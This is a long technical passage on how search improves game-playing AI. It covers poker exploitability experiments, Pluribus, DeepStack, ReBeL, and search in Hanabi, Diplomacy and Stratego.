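In small flop hold'em, the 200-bucket blueprint with search has an exploitability of 9.56 mbb/h, compared with 9.13 for the 30,000-bucket blueprint without search. Search therefore reduced exploitability slightly less than a 150-fold increase in buckets did. Interpolating between the 2,000-bucket and 30,000-bucket results gives an equivalent increase of about 140-fold. The same calculation for large flop hold'em gives about 110-fold.

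In turn hold'em, by contrast, going from 200 buckets to 20,000 only about halves exploitability, from 684.6 to 345.5, while search on the smallest blueprint reduces it to 113.3. Search therefore lowered exploitability more than a 100-fold increase in buckets did. The table doesn't show how many buckets would match search, because no blueprint comes close without it.

### How turn hold'em gives 180,000

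To get a number, one has to assume that the trend continues. The usual way is to plot exploitability against the number of buckets with both axes on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means that every tenfold increase in buckets cuts exploitability by the same percentage. In turn hold'em, the first tenfold increase cut it by 32% and the second by 26%. A line through the first and last points gives an average of 29%:

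exploitability = 684.6 · (buckets / 200)^(−0.1485)

Setting this equal to 113.3 and solving for the increase in buckets gives

increase = (684.6 / 113.3)^(1/0.1485) = 6.04^6.73 ≈ 180,000

On this line, a blueprint would need about 36 million buckets to match 200 buckets with search. That is about 180,000 times as many, which rounded down to a power of ten matches the 100,000 in the TED talk. Neither flop game gives a figure close to that, so if the number comes from this paper, it almost certainly comes from turn hold'em.

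The 100,000 figure reflects how little adding buckets helps in this game at least as much as how well search works. Search cut exploitability by a factor of six, which the formula, with its exponent of 6.73, converts into a 180,000-fold increase in buckets. Halving exploitability takes about 106 times as many buckets on the turn, but only five or six times as many in the flop games. In small flop hold'em, search cut exploitability by a factor of nine, yet this was equivalent to only a 140-fold increase in buckets.

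The high exponent also makes the result very sensitive to small differences in the data. A line through only the first two points gives about a 45,000-fold increase, and a line through only the last two gives about a 560,000-fold increase.

### Where the line has to bend

The largest turn blueprint had 20,000 buckets, and the calculation extends the line to 1,800 times that number, or about 36 million. The line can't stay straight much further. With 55 million buckets, every combination of cards would have its own bucket, so the blueprint would solve the game itself and its exploitability would be close to zero, but the line gives 107 mbb/h.

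The problem is more obvious for the larger blueprints. With search, the 20,000-bucket blueprint has an exploitability of 70.68 mbb/h. On the fitted line, a blueprint would need 875 million buckets to match this without search, nearly 16 times the number of card combinations that could be sorted into them.

The true curve must therefore drop below the line somewhere between 20,000 and 55 million buckets. If it drops before 36 million, fewer buckets can match the search, and the factor is smaller than 180,000. The data only show that the factor is between 100, the largest increase Brown and Sandholm tested, and 276,000, the increase that would remove all grouping.

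The flop games suggest that the bend could come early. In large flop hold'em, going from 200 buckets to 2,000 cut exploitability by 42%, and going from 2,000 to 30,000 cut it by the equivalent of 69% per tenfold increase. In small flop hold'em, the reduction per tenfold increase similarly rose from 58% to 70%. Blueprints apparently improve faster once the number of buckets is a noticeable fraction of the number of real combinations.

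The turn blueprints had not reached that stage. Their 20,000 buckets amount to 0.04% of the combinations, while 2,000 buckets on the flop are already 0.16%. Suppose that the turn curve also steepens at 0.16%, which is about 86,000 buckets, and then falls as quickly as the flop curves did. It would reach 113.3 mbb/h at about 490,000 buckets, an increase of roughly 2,500 over the original 200. This is a guess based on two other games, but it shows that a moderate bend could reduce the factor about seventyfold. (The result happens to fall within the range in the Latent Space notes, though nothing suggests that the hosts calculated it this way.)

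### What "model size" means here

The poker blueprints are tables. Each entry holds the probability of an action for one bucket after one sequence of bets, so more buckets mean a longer table. A listener who knows language models would probably assume that "the model" is a neural network and that its size is the number of parameters, but these experiments don't show how a neural network's play would improve if it were 100,000 times larger.

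Even the table could not grow by a factor of 100,000 in turn hold'em. Hands are grouped only on the turn, so the smallest blueprint still stores all 1,286,792 combinations on the flop separately. With at least two actions for each combination and eight bytes per probability, storing them takes about 20 megabytes for a single sequence of bets. Brown and Sandholm give the size of the complete, ungrouped strategy as 35 gigabytes. The full table is therefore at most about 1,700 times larger than the smallest blueprint, and probably much less, because the flop has many betting sequences. The factor of 100,000 can only refer to the number of buckets.

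The claim that the larger model would also have to train 100,000 times longer does not appear in the paper, which gives no training times. Larger tables take longer to solve, but the increase depends on the algorithm.

### Why search does so well in this test

In turn hold'em, the program starts to search as soon as the turn card is dealt and, as in Libratus, searches to the end of the hand. The blueprint begins to group hands at the same point, so search replaces all of the strategy that grouping had made worse.

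The search also solves a much smaller problem than the blueprint does. Once four public cards are on the table, an opponent can hold only 1,128 pairs of private cards. The program can treat each pair separately because it solves the game only for those public cards. A blueprint that treats each pair separately must cover every set of public cards in advance, so it needs 55 million entries for each sequence of bets. Jones gave a similar explanation for the efficiency of search in Hex.

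The blueprint still matters because it supplies the play before the turn and the estimates of what each opposing hand is worth. Errors in both probably explain most of the 113.3 mbb/h that remain. But search helped a great deal even with the crudest blueprint, and the 200-bucket blueprints had the largest proportional gain in all three games. Brown told Latent Space that language models are different. He thinks a model needs a certain level of ability before it can benefit from extra thinking, just as a pigeon would not get better at chess by thinking about it for a thousand years. Poker search can work from a weaker starting point because the rules determine exactly who wins each hand.

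### How much depends on the search method

The factor also depends on how the program solves the subgame. The next table compares several methods on the 200-bucket turn blueprint. The last column uses the straight line where no blueprint in the experiment did as well as the search.

| Method | Exploitability (mbb/h) | Equivalent increase in buckets |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 684.6 | 1 |
| Resolve | 454.9 | 12 |
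| Maxmargin with blueprint payoffs | 427.6 | 19 |
| Unsafe solving | 130.4 | 71,000 (extrapolated) |
| Resolve with estimated payoffs | 120.6 | 120,000 (extrapolated) |
| Best variant | 113.3 | 180,000 (extrapolated) |

With Resolve, an older safe method that may return the blueprint unchanged, search was worth only 12 times as many buckets, so guaranteeing safety gives up much of the benefit of search. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with an opponent who may hold one of two hands, which the program estimates are worth 1 and 10 to her. One new strategy would lower these values to 0.99 and 9.99. Another would raise the first to 1.01 and lower the second to 0. A safe method has to choose the first strategy, because the second lets one hand earn slightly more. If the estimates might be off by even a little, the second strategy is clearly better.

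The best variant avoids this by treating each estimate as uncertain and making allowances for mistakes the opponent has already made. In these experiments, however, Brown and Sandholm decided how uncertain each estimate was by comparing it with the true value in the full game, which a program would not know in a game too large to solve. Resolve with estimated payoffs did almost as well without using the true values or making allowances for mistakes, and its factor of 120,000 is even closer to Brown's number.

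Unsafe solving also did well here, but in large flop hold'em with 30,000 buckets it did worse than no search, so its effect there can't be expressed as an increase in buckets.

### The measure and the cost of searching

All these comparisons use exploitability. A factor based on winnings against ordinary opponents could be very different, but the tests against Baby Tartanian8 can't provide one because they didn't include a larger blueprint. No one can repeat the comparison in full hold'em either, because exact exploitability is infeasible to compute there.

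The paper also tested only one amount of search per method, so its results compare search with no search and can't show what another 20 seconds would add. The Hex experiments did vary the amount of search. Brown cited their exchange rate of 10 to 15 in the same talk, rounding it to 10 to 10. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the first search a program does may be worth far more than any later increase.

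The search also adds computation during play. Its 20 seconds are 2,000 times as long as the 10 milliseconds the earlier program needed for a decision, and it may have used far more processors. Brown lists 1,200 processor cores for running Libratus. If the search used that many for 20 seconds, it took almost seven core hours per hand. The program has to repeat this computation in every hand, while a larger blueprint needs extra computation only once, when it is created.

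### The case for the claim

The extrapolation is weak, but the evidence that search makes a poker strategy much less exploitable is strong. The best variant of search reduced the exploitability of all nine blueprints by factors of 4.4 to 9.3. In turn hold'em, the crudest blueprint with search was only a third as exploitable as the most detailed one without it. Brown turned to search after spending, by his account, three years making his models 100 times larger. In turn hold'em, an increase of that size halved exploitability, while search reduced it to about a sixth without any change to the blueprint.

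The factor may also be larger in full hold'em than in these small games. More buckets helped much less in the game with three betting rounds than in the games with two, and full hold'em has four rounds, with 2.4 billion combinations in the last. The number of buckets could therefore grow much further before every combination had its own, so the curve could stay nearly flat for longer. Nobody has measured this, and the evidence for a trend comes from only three games, which also differ in their bet sizes.

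Search would have been much cheaper than a larger blueprint even at the factor of about 100 that the tables support directly. Brown estimates that training Libratus cost about $100,000. If costs grow in proportion to size, a blueprint 100 times larger would have cost $10 million, and one 100,000 times larger would have cost $10 billion. At the same price per core hour, all of Libratus's subgame solving cost about $100,000.

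## Pluribus: cheap search against five opponents

Every Libratus search ran to the end of the hand, so the program could search only late in the hand, when little was left to play. With six players, the remaining game is usually too large to search to the end. Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm developed with Facebook and presented in 2019, often stops its search before the end of the hand, much as a chess program stops before the end of the game. It beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em using 28 processor cores and a blueprint that cost less than $150 to compute.

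Stopping a search before the end of the game is harder in poker than in chess. According to Moravčík and colleagues, nobody had a theoretically sound way to do it in poker before DeepStack in 2017.

### Why a poker position has no single value

Brown's thesis slides show how the lookahead that chess programs normally use fails when information is hidden. The example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which scissors doubles the stakes. Player 1 chooses first but keeps the choice secret until player 2 has chosen. The table gives player 1's result in points.

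| Player 1 chooses | Player 2: rock | Player 2: paper | Player 2: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

At equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who plays this way, rock earns player 1 an average of 0.4 × 0 − 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0, and paper and scissors also earn zero.

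Now suppose player 1 is a program that searches one move ahead using these equilibrium values. All three resulting positions are worth zero, so every mixture of moves has the same expected value, and the program might choose rock 80% of the time and the other two 10% each. Player 2 can respond by always playing paper, which makes the program lose an average of 0.6 points per round.

The search failed even though its value estimates were exactly right for an opponent who sticks to the equilibrium. A real opponent can adapt, so the value of choosing rock depends on how often the program chooses it, whereas a good chess move is good however often a program plays it. In poker, betting with the best possible hand earns little if a player bets only with such hands, because everyone will fold.

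### Letting players choose how to continue

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) solves this by letting the opponent choose, where the search stops, one of several strategies for the rest of the game. Each strategy gives the position a different value.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, the choices could be always rock, always paper and always scissors. If player 1 chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the average results are

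- against always rock: p − 2s
- against always paper: 2s − r
- against always scissors: 2r − 2p

The game is the same for both players, so the most that player 1 can guarantee is zero. To guarantee it, player 1 needs all three results to be at least zero, which means p must be at least 2s, 2s at least r, and r at least p. That is possible only if p, 2s and r are equal, which gives 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors.

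The result depends on which opponent strategies the search includes. If the search left out the strategy of always playing scissors, it would choose paper 80% of the time and scissors 20%, and its expected gain would be 0.4 points per round. An opponent who always played scissors would then win an average of 1.6 points per round.

Poker has far too many strategies to list, but a few can be enough because the opponent can choose a different one in each situation. Ten strategies across 100 situations give 10^100 combinations. The opponent must make the same choice in situations that look the same to them, since otherwise they would be using information about cards they can't see.

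One way to create these strategies is to distort the blueprint. Pluribus multiplies the probability of one action (folding, calling or raising) by five, then rescales all three to total 100%. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30%, the version biased towards raising folds 9%, calls 23% and raises 68%. Another way is to compute a strong response to the program's current strategy, add it to the list, search again and repeat.

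Brown, Sandholm and Amos prove that the search would find an equilibrium strategy if it were given the value of an equilibrium strategy against every possible continuation. They tested a short list of continuations in hold'em with only two betting rounds, where they could compute exploitability exactly. The opponent opened with a bet that was missing from the program's abstraction. With one value per position, the search was more exploitable than rounding the bet to a nearby size. With more values it was much less exploitable than rounding, and with 16 it did almost as well as if the abstraction had included the bet. The subgame was about 10,000 times smaller than one that continued to the end of the hand.

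### Attaching values to beliefs

DeepStack solves the same problem by including the players' beliefs in the description of a position. In rock-paper-scissors, "player 1 has chosen rock" has no definite value, but "player 1 chose rock with probability 0.8, paper with 0.1 and scissors with 0.1" has a value of −0.6. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes that, in practice, a value network for a game with hidden information needs both players' beliefs as input.

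Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain why this works by imagining a card game in which each player has one card that only a referee can see. On each turn, the player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each of the 52 possible cards, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the real card. Everyone hears the announcement and sees the action, so they can all work out the same probabilities for each player's card. No player has private information any more, and programs can search the game much as they search chess. However, each position now includes 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold.

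DeepStack looks ahead four actions and considers only a few bet sizes, which leaves a game of about ten million decision points that it can solve in under five seconds on one graphics card. However, training its value networks took a lot of computation, partly because they have to learn what every hand is worth under any combination of beliefs about the players' cards.

DeepStack trained on random situations, most of which would never come up in real play. The 2020 program, ReBeL, instead learns from games against itself, as AlphaZero does. In a simplified form of hold'em, a network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful, while self-play training worked well. ReBeL beat Dong Kim, who had done best of the four professionals against Libratus, by 165 mbb/h over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69. It also beat Slumbot, the 2018 computer champion, by 45 mbb/h with a standard error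 of 5.

The quality of the value network matters a lot. Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020) found in *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* that their reimplementation of DeepStack lost to Slumbot. Their program Supremus, which has the same basic design but better networks and a better solving algorithm, beat Slumbot by a very large margin.

Using several values per position reduces the computation each search needs. A belief-based network for two-player hold'em has more than 2,000 inputs, and the program must rerun it whenever the search changes its strategy, about 500 times per search. With several values per position, the program evaluates each position only once, and a network with 34 inputs is enough. However, this method needs a reasonably good blueprint to start from, while ReBeL can learn without one.

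### A small blueprint with and without search

Brown, Sandholm and Amos used the continuation method in Modicum, a two-player program that runs on a 4-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, about what a laptop has. They tested it against Slumbot and Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 champion, neither of which uses search. Results are in mbb/h, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
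|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several values per position | +6 ± 5 | +11 ± 9 |

Search improved the same blueprint's results by 63 mbb/h against Baby Tartanian8 and 22 mbb/h against Slumbot. Libratus, which used far more hardware, had gained 71 mbb/h from search against Baby Tartanian8.

Even search with one value per position provided most of the gain against Baby Tartanian8, although it had been highly exploitable in the two-round game. As in the Libratus tests, the opponent was fixed and could not adapt to exploit the weakness.

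Modicum's blueprint took 700 core hours to compute, compared with about 250,000 for Slumbot's strategy and 2 million for Baby Tartanian8's. With search, Modicum beat Baby Tartanian8, whose strategy had taken about 2,900 times as much computation to create. This figure needs no extrapolation, unlike the factor of 100,000 from Brown's TED talk.

The ratio is still not a precise exchange rate, because the three programs computed their strategies in different ways. It is also large partly because the extra computation helped so little. Slumbot's strategy took about 360 times as much computation as Modicum's blueprint but beat it by only 11 mbb/h.

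Modicum takes about 20 seconds per hand, or at most 80 core-seconds. The 2 million core hours used for Baby Tartanian8 would therefore be enough for at least 90 million hands of search.

Modicum normally evaluates positions at the end of the second betting round by playing out the rest of the hand a few times. When it used a small neural network instead, it lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 11 mbb/h. The less accurate evaluator therefore lowered Modicum's result by about 17 mbb/h, over a quarter of what search had added.

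### How Pluribus searches

Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that Pluribus's blueprint took eight days on a 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, which would cost about $144 at cloud prices. Libratus's blueprint took 6 million core hours. Pluribus's blueprint is very crude. It sorts all hands into 200 groups in each betting round after the first, so each group in the second round covers about 6,400 combinations of cards.

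Pluribus mostly follows the blueprint in the first round and always searches after that. The search treats every hand in the current round separately and sorts the hands in each later round into 500 groups. If three or more players reach the second round, the search stops at the start of the third round or after the second raise, whichever comes first. From the third round on, or with only two players left, the search continues to the end of the hand.

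Where the search stops early, each remaining player, including Pluribus, chooses among four strategies: the blueprint and versions of it biased towards folding, calling and raising. In Modicum, only the opponent had this choice, which made the program play too cautiously.

Before each action, Pluribus works out what it would do with every hand it could hold, then chooses the action for its actual hand. This keeps its bluffs in proportion to its strong bets. Its search uses unsafe solving, which assumes that opponents have been playing the strategy Pluribus calculated for them. To reduce the risk of relying on this assumption, Pluribus starts each search at the beginning of the current betting round, which allows for opponents who have changed their strategy during the round.

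Pluribus takes between 1 and 33 seconds to run a single search. In games against copies of itself, it averages 20 seconds per hand, or at most 0.16 core hours on 28 cores. Libratus used about 25 core hours per hand.

### The estimate of five orders of magnitude

Brown and Sandholm (2019) write in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that limiting the depth of the search, instead of always searching to the end of the hand as Libratus did, reduced the computation and memory needed by "probably at least five orders of magnitude" (a factor of 100,000). Brown's TED talk also gives a factor of 100,000, but there he is comparing search with a larger model.

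Nobody could directly check the estimated factor of 100,000, since Brown and Sandholm think a useful search to the end of the hand is probably infeasible with more than three players in the second round. Facebook AI (2019) gives a more cautious figure in its announcement, saying that earlier methods could not have handled six players even with 10,000 times as much computation. In the two-player test from 2018, limiting the depth made the subgame about 10,000 times smaller. Each additional player makes the game much larger, so a factor of 100,000 is plausible for six players.

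### Ten thousand hands against professionals

In June 2019, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against 13 professionals, five at a time. Each professional had won more than $1 million at poker, and they shared $50,000 according to their results.

Pluribus won an estimated 48 mbb/h, with a standard error of 25. Brown and Sandholm's one-sided test of whether Pluribus was winning gave a p-value of 0.028. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/h, so a two-sided test would have narrowly missed the usual significance threshold. The match is good evidence that Pluribus was better than its opponents, but the margin is very uncertain.

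Kim and Sandholm (2026) point out in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that Pluribus lost chips over the 10,000 hands. Its win rate of 48 mbb/h is an estimate from AIVAT, a method that removes much of the luck. If dealing a card raises Pluribus's expected winnings from $300 to $500, AIVAT treats the extra $200 as luck and subtracts it. It makes similar corrections for Pluribus's own random choices and for the other hands Pluribus might have held. Good and bad luck balance out on average, so the corrections favour nobody, even if the value estimates behind them are poor. In this match they cut the variance by a factor of about nine, making the 10,000 hands about as informative as 90,000 uncorrected ones.

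This works only if researchers set the value estimates before they see the results. Kim and Sandholm showed that fitting the estimates to Pluribus's published hands afterwards could make every player appear to have won more than 2,000 mbb/h, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. They stress that the original Pluribus results were correct.

In a second experiment, professionals each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. The copies could not collude, because Pluribus receives no information about who its opponents are.

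| Professional | Result (mbb/h) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Darren Elias | −40 | 22 |
| Chris Ferguson | −25 | 20 |
| Linus Loeliger | −5 | 10 |

Elias and Ferguson together lost 33 mbb/h, with a standard error of 15. Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this form of poker, played later, and his result was statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

None of these matches shows how much search contributed, because Pluribus always played with it. Brown and Sandholm explain that measuring the effect of each improvement would have been too expensive. The best evidence is still Modicum's results from two-player poker.

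### What six players take away

With more than two players, even an equilibrium strategy can lose on average. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players choose places on a ring and want to be as far from each other as possible. With three players on a clock face, one equilibrium is 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, another is 1, 5 and 9, and a third is 2, 6 and 10. If each player follows a different one, they might end up at 12, 5 and 10. The players at 10 and 12 then do badly because they are only two hours apart, even though all three followed an equilibrium. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any two equilibrium strategies form an equilibrium together.

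Even if equilibrium play were safe, Pluribus might not achieve it. The algorithm that computes its blueprint is guaranteed to approach an equilibrium only in two-player zero-sum games, and ReBeL's guarantees have the same limit. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to consistently beat strong humans, so the main evidence of Pluribus's strength is its match results.

Those results come from games in which the professionals had agreed not to collude. Facebook AI notes that poker offers few opportunities to communicate or form alliances, and that existing self-play methods fail in some very simple coordination games.

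## Hanabi, Diplomacy and Stratego: search with partners, negotiation and much hidden information

Players in Go, chess and poker gain little from cooperating, and a hold'em player's two private cards allow only 1,326 hands. Researchers have also tried search in three games that don't meet both conditions. Hanabi players form a team, Diplomacy players need allies they can't fully trust, and Stratego players hide so many pieces that no program can list the possibilities. Search improved play in all three, but the gain depended heavily on how well the program could predict the other players.

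### Hanabi: searching on top of an agreed convention

In Hanabi, two to five players try to build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. The team scores a point for every card it places, up to 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a teammate a hint. Because hints are limited, good teams agree in advance on what a hint or a discard implies.

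Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, treat such an agreement as a blueprint, a policy that every player knows. In the simplest version of their method, one player searches and the others follow the blueprint:

1. The searcher keeps a list of all the hands she might hold, with their probabilities.
2. When a partner acts, she removes every hand that would have led the partner to act differently under the blueprint. If the partner discards, but would have given a hint on seeing a certain hand, she can't be holding that hand.
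3. On her own turn, she tries each legal action in many simulated games. She draws her hand from the list, and all players follow the blueprint after the first action.
4. She plays the action with the highest average score, unless it beats the blueprint's choice by less than 0.05 points.

The table gives average scores in the two-player game, with the share of perfect games in brackets.

| Blueprint | No search | One player searches | Both players search |
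|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot (hand-written rules) | 22.99 (29.6%) | 24.21 (59.1%) | 24.46 (64.8%) |
| DQN (learned) | 23.45 (46.8%) | 24.30 (63.5%) | 24.49 (67.7%) |
| SAD (best earlier learned policy) | 24.08 (56.1%) | 24.53 (71.1%) | 24.61 (75.5%) |

With one player searching, SmartBot, the weakest blueprint, scored higher than SAD, the strongest, did without search. Search added fewer points to SAD, which was already closer to the perfect score of 25. It removed about 60% of SmartBot's shortfall and about half of SAD's. Experienced players guessed that the best humans might reach a perfect score in 60% to 70% of two-player games.

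*Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) also found that search helped less when the blueprint was very strong, and more in a harder variant with fewer hints. But this method retrains the network during the game, so its results don't count as gains with fixed weights.

If both players search independently, each wrongly interprets the other's moves as blueprint moves, and Lerer and colleagues found that such teams play poorly. They solved this by having each player reproduce the partner's search exactly, including its random numbers, for every situation the partner might be in. There can be nearly ten million such situations, so the players delay the calculation until later moves have ruled most of them out. With SmartBot, the most thorough version needed about 1,200 times as many simulations as search by one player and added only another 0.27 points.

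A newer system, Ataraxos, lets every player search without reproducing the others' searches. It draws possible hands from a neural network trained to predict the hidden cards, rather than keeping a list of them, an approach taken from *Learned Belief Search* (2021). *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports perfect scores in 27% of five-player games without search, 39% with one player searching and 58% with all five searching. Each search changes the shared policy by only a limited amount, which probably helps keep the players' predictions of one another accurate.

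All these teams consist of programs that share a policy. Lerer and colleagues note that their method assumes perfect knowledge of the partners' policies, which no program has when its partners are human.

### Diplomacy: one turn of equilibrium search

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. A player who controls 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. Players write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack or defence, and players can rarely win without such help, even though only one of them can win outright.

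*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer et al., 2020) studies a version of Diplomacy without messages, where players can signal only through their moves. Each unit has 26 valid orders on average, so a player with ten units has about 10^14 possible combinations of orders.

The Diplomacy program SearchBot starts from a blueprint trained to imitate above-average players in 46,148 online games. On every turn, it uses the blueprint to find each player's most likely combinations of orders, usually five times as many combinations as the player has units. To evaluate a set of orders for all seven players, it simulates two or three more rounds of movement in which everyone follows the blueprint, then uses a learned estimate of the final scores. It adjusts the probabilities of all seven players' choices with the same kind of regret calculation that Libratus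 uses. It repeats this process up to 4,096 times, then chooses its own orders using the resulting probabilities. A turn takes 2 to 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

To isolate the effect of search, Gray and colleagues put one program in a game with six copies of another. A player as good as its opponents would average 14.3% of the points. DipNet is an older program that also imitates humans. BRBot searches but assumes that the other players follow the blueprint.

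| Single player | Against six DipNets | Against six blueprints | Against six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 20.2% | – | 0.9% |
| BRBot | 67.3% | 69.3% | 11.1% |
| SearchBot | 51.1% | 52.7% | – |

Search raised the same blueprint's score against DipNet from 20.2% to 51.1%. BRBot did even better against opponents that don't search, because its assumption about them was correct or nearly correct, but it scored below average against six SearchBots. SearchBot gives up some of its score against predictable opponents in return for protection against those that respond to its plans.

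Two leading human players, Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, also looked for weaknesses by playing alone against six copies of a program. They averaged 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot, in 35 games each. They always played SearchBot last, when they had the most practice, which makes its result more impressive. But six copies of one program may predict each other unusually well, which would hurt anyone playing against them.

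In 116 anonymous games on a popular website, SearchBot scored 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, and ranked 17th of 901 players.

### Why the search has to stay close to human play

SearchBot's simulations are useful only if the blueprint predicts what people will do. Self-play works well in two-player zero-sum games, but when players need to cooperate, it can produce conventions that work among agents that share them but that no human uses. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) reports that a self-play method was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several humans.

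Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed a method called piKL that penalizes a policy for departing from human play. It gives each action a probability

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

Here τ(a) is the probability that a human would choose the action, Q(a) is its estimated value, and λ sets how closely the policy follows human habits. Suppose humans choose action A 90% of the time and B 10%, and Q is 0.20 for A and 0.30 for B. The policy then chooses B 11% of the time with λ = 1, 23% with λ = 0.1, and 94% with λ = 0.02.

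*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), which applies the method to Hanabi with human partners, reports that some settings predict human moves at least as well as pure imitation and play much better. A little search makes the model of strong players more accurate because imitation copies many mistakes that strong players avoid.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of planning in self-play training as well. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, its two programs ranked first and third by Elo.

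### Cicero: planning moves and messages

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, plays the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate privately before each turn. It combines piKL with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on messages from 40,408 human games.

Cicero first uses the conversation to update its estimate of what a human would do in each player's position. It then uses piKL to predict the other players' moves from both what they have said and what would benefit them. If England promises to withdraw but would gain by attacking, Cicero can predict an attack without deciding whether the message was a lie. It chooses its own move with a smaller λ, so it can depart from human habits where they are poor. Finally, it gives the language model the moves it plans for itself and those it seeks from its partner, and the language model writes a message that fits them.

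Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league, with an average score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. The opponents didn't know they were playing against a program, and negotiation rounds lasted only five minutes, which may have helped its occasional contradictory messages go unnoticed.

These results don't show how much planning contributed, because no version of Cicero without planning played in the league. To test how planning affected the messages, Bakhtin and colleagues had experts judge messages for 126 situations from a language model that received the state of the game and from one that also received the planned moves. The plan raised the share of messages consistent with Cicero's intended moves from 83% to 93%, and the share of notably good messages from 29% to 37%.

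Cicero also searched over messages in a limited way. It estimated how each candidate message would change the other players' moves and discarded messages that would make its own plan less valuable. Experts compared kept and discarded messages in 127 test situations and preferred the kept ones 62% of the time, only moderately better than chance. A message is harder to judge than a move because its effect depends on how a person will interpret it. Cicero's planning considered only the current turn, so it ignored how a message might affect trust later in the game.

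### Stratego: more hidden states than a program can list

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until the piece fights. The pieces can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways.

The poker methods DeepStack, ReBeL and Libratus can't handle this much hidden information because they need a probability or a payoff for every hand a player might hold. Lerer and colleagues had pointed to the same limit in their own method, which tracks up to ten million possibilities in Hanabi.

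DeepMind's 2022 program DeepNash avoided the problem by not searching during play. It chose its moves directly from a policy learned through self-play. DeepMind (2022) reported an all-time top-three ranking among human experts on the website Gravon, though Sokota and colleagues note that few strong players still used the site by then. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9 against human players, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won.

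Ataraxos, which reached a higher level of play in 2025, does search. Before each move, it draws possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces from a trained belief network. It then runs 1,000 simulations of 40 moves each, with its own policy playing both sides, and averages its value estimates of the resulting positions. Finally, it sets its move probabilities with nearly the same formula as piKL, using its own policy in place of human play and a λ of about 0.02. A move gains probability only if it does better in the simulations, and the policy limits how much it gains.

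Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, in a 20-game series with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash's training would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

### How much search added in Stratego

Most of Ataraxos's advantage seems to come from training. The table shows its ratings with different kinds of search.

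| Version | Seconds per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.004 | 2,095 |
| 200 simulations, 10 moves deep | 0.26 | 2,169 |
| 1,000 simulations, 40 moves deep | 1.26 | 2,218 |
| The same, without the learned belief network | 1.07 | 2,148 |
| The same, without the limit on departing from the policy | 1.26 | 1,733 |

The full search added 123 rating points, equivalent to an expected score of 67% against the policy alone. It took about 300 times as long per move, so each doubling of time added roughly 15 points, a tenth of AlphaGo Zero's average gain per doubling. Strong Stratego play involves a lot of randomness, which narrows rating gaps, so the comparison with Go exaggerates the difference. If search also added 123 points against Niemeijer, Ataraxos would have scored about 74% without it, instead of the 85% it scored with it.

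The last row shows that search can do serious harm. Without the limit, the program almost always chose the move with the highest simulated value and scored 362 points lower than its policy did without search. Sokota and colleagues explain that such a search exploits peculiarities of the network that other opponents don't share. The simulations assume an opponent who plays like Ataraxos, so a plan that works only against such an opponent gets a high value.

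Niemeijer also played the program with and without search in Barrage, a variant with eight pieces per player. He lost to the policy alone by 21 wins to 26, with 3 draws, and then to the version with search by 14 to 31, with 5 draws. The program's score rose from 55% to 67%. The difference could be chance, since each series had only 50 games, but Niemeijer already knew the program's style by the second series, which should have helped him. The policy had also beaten two other leading players, so it was above the human level even without search.

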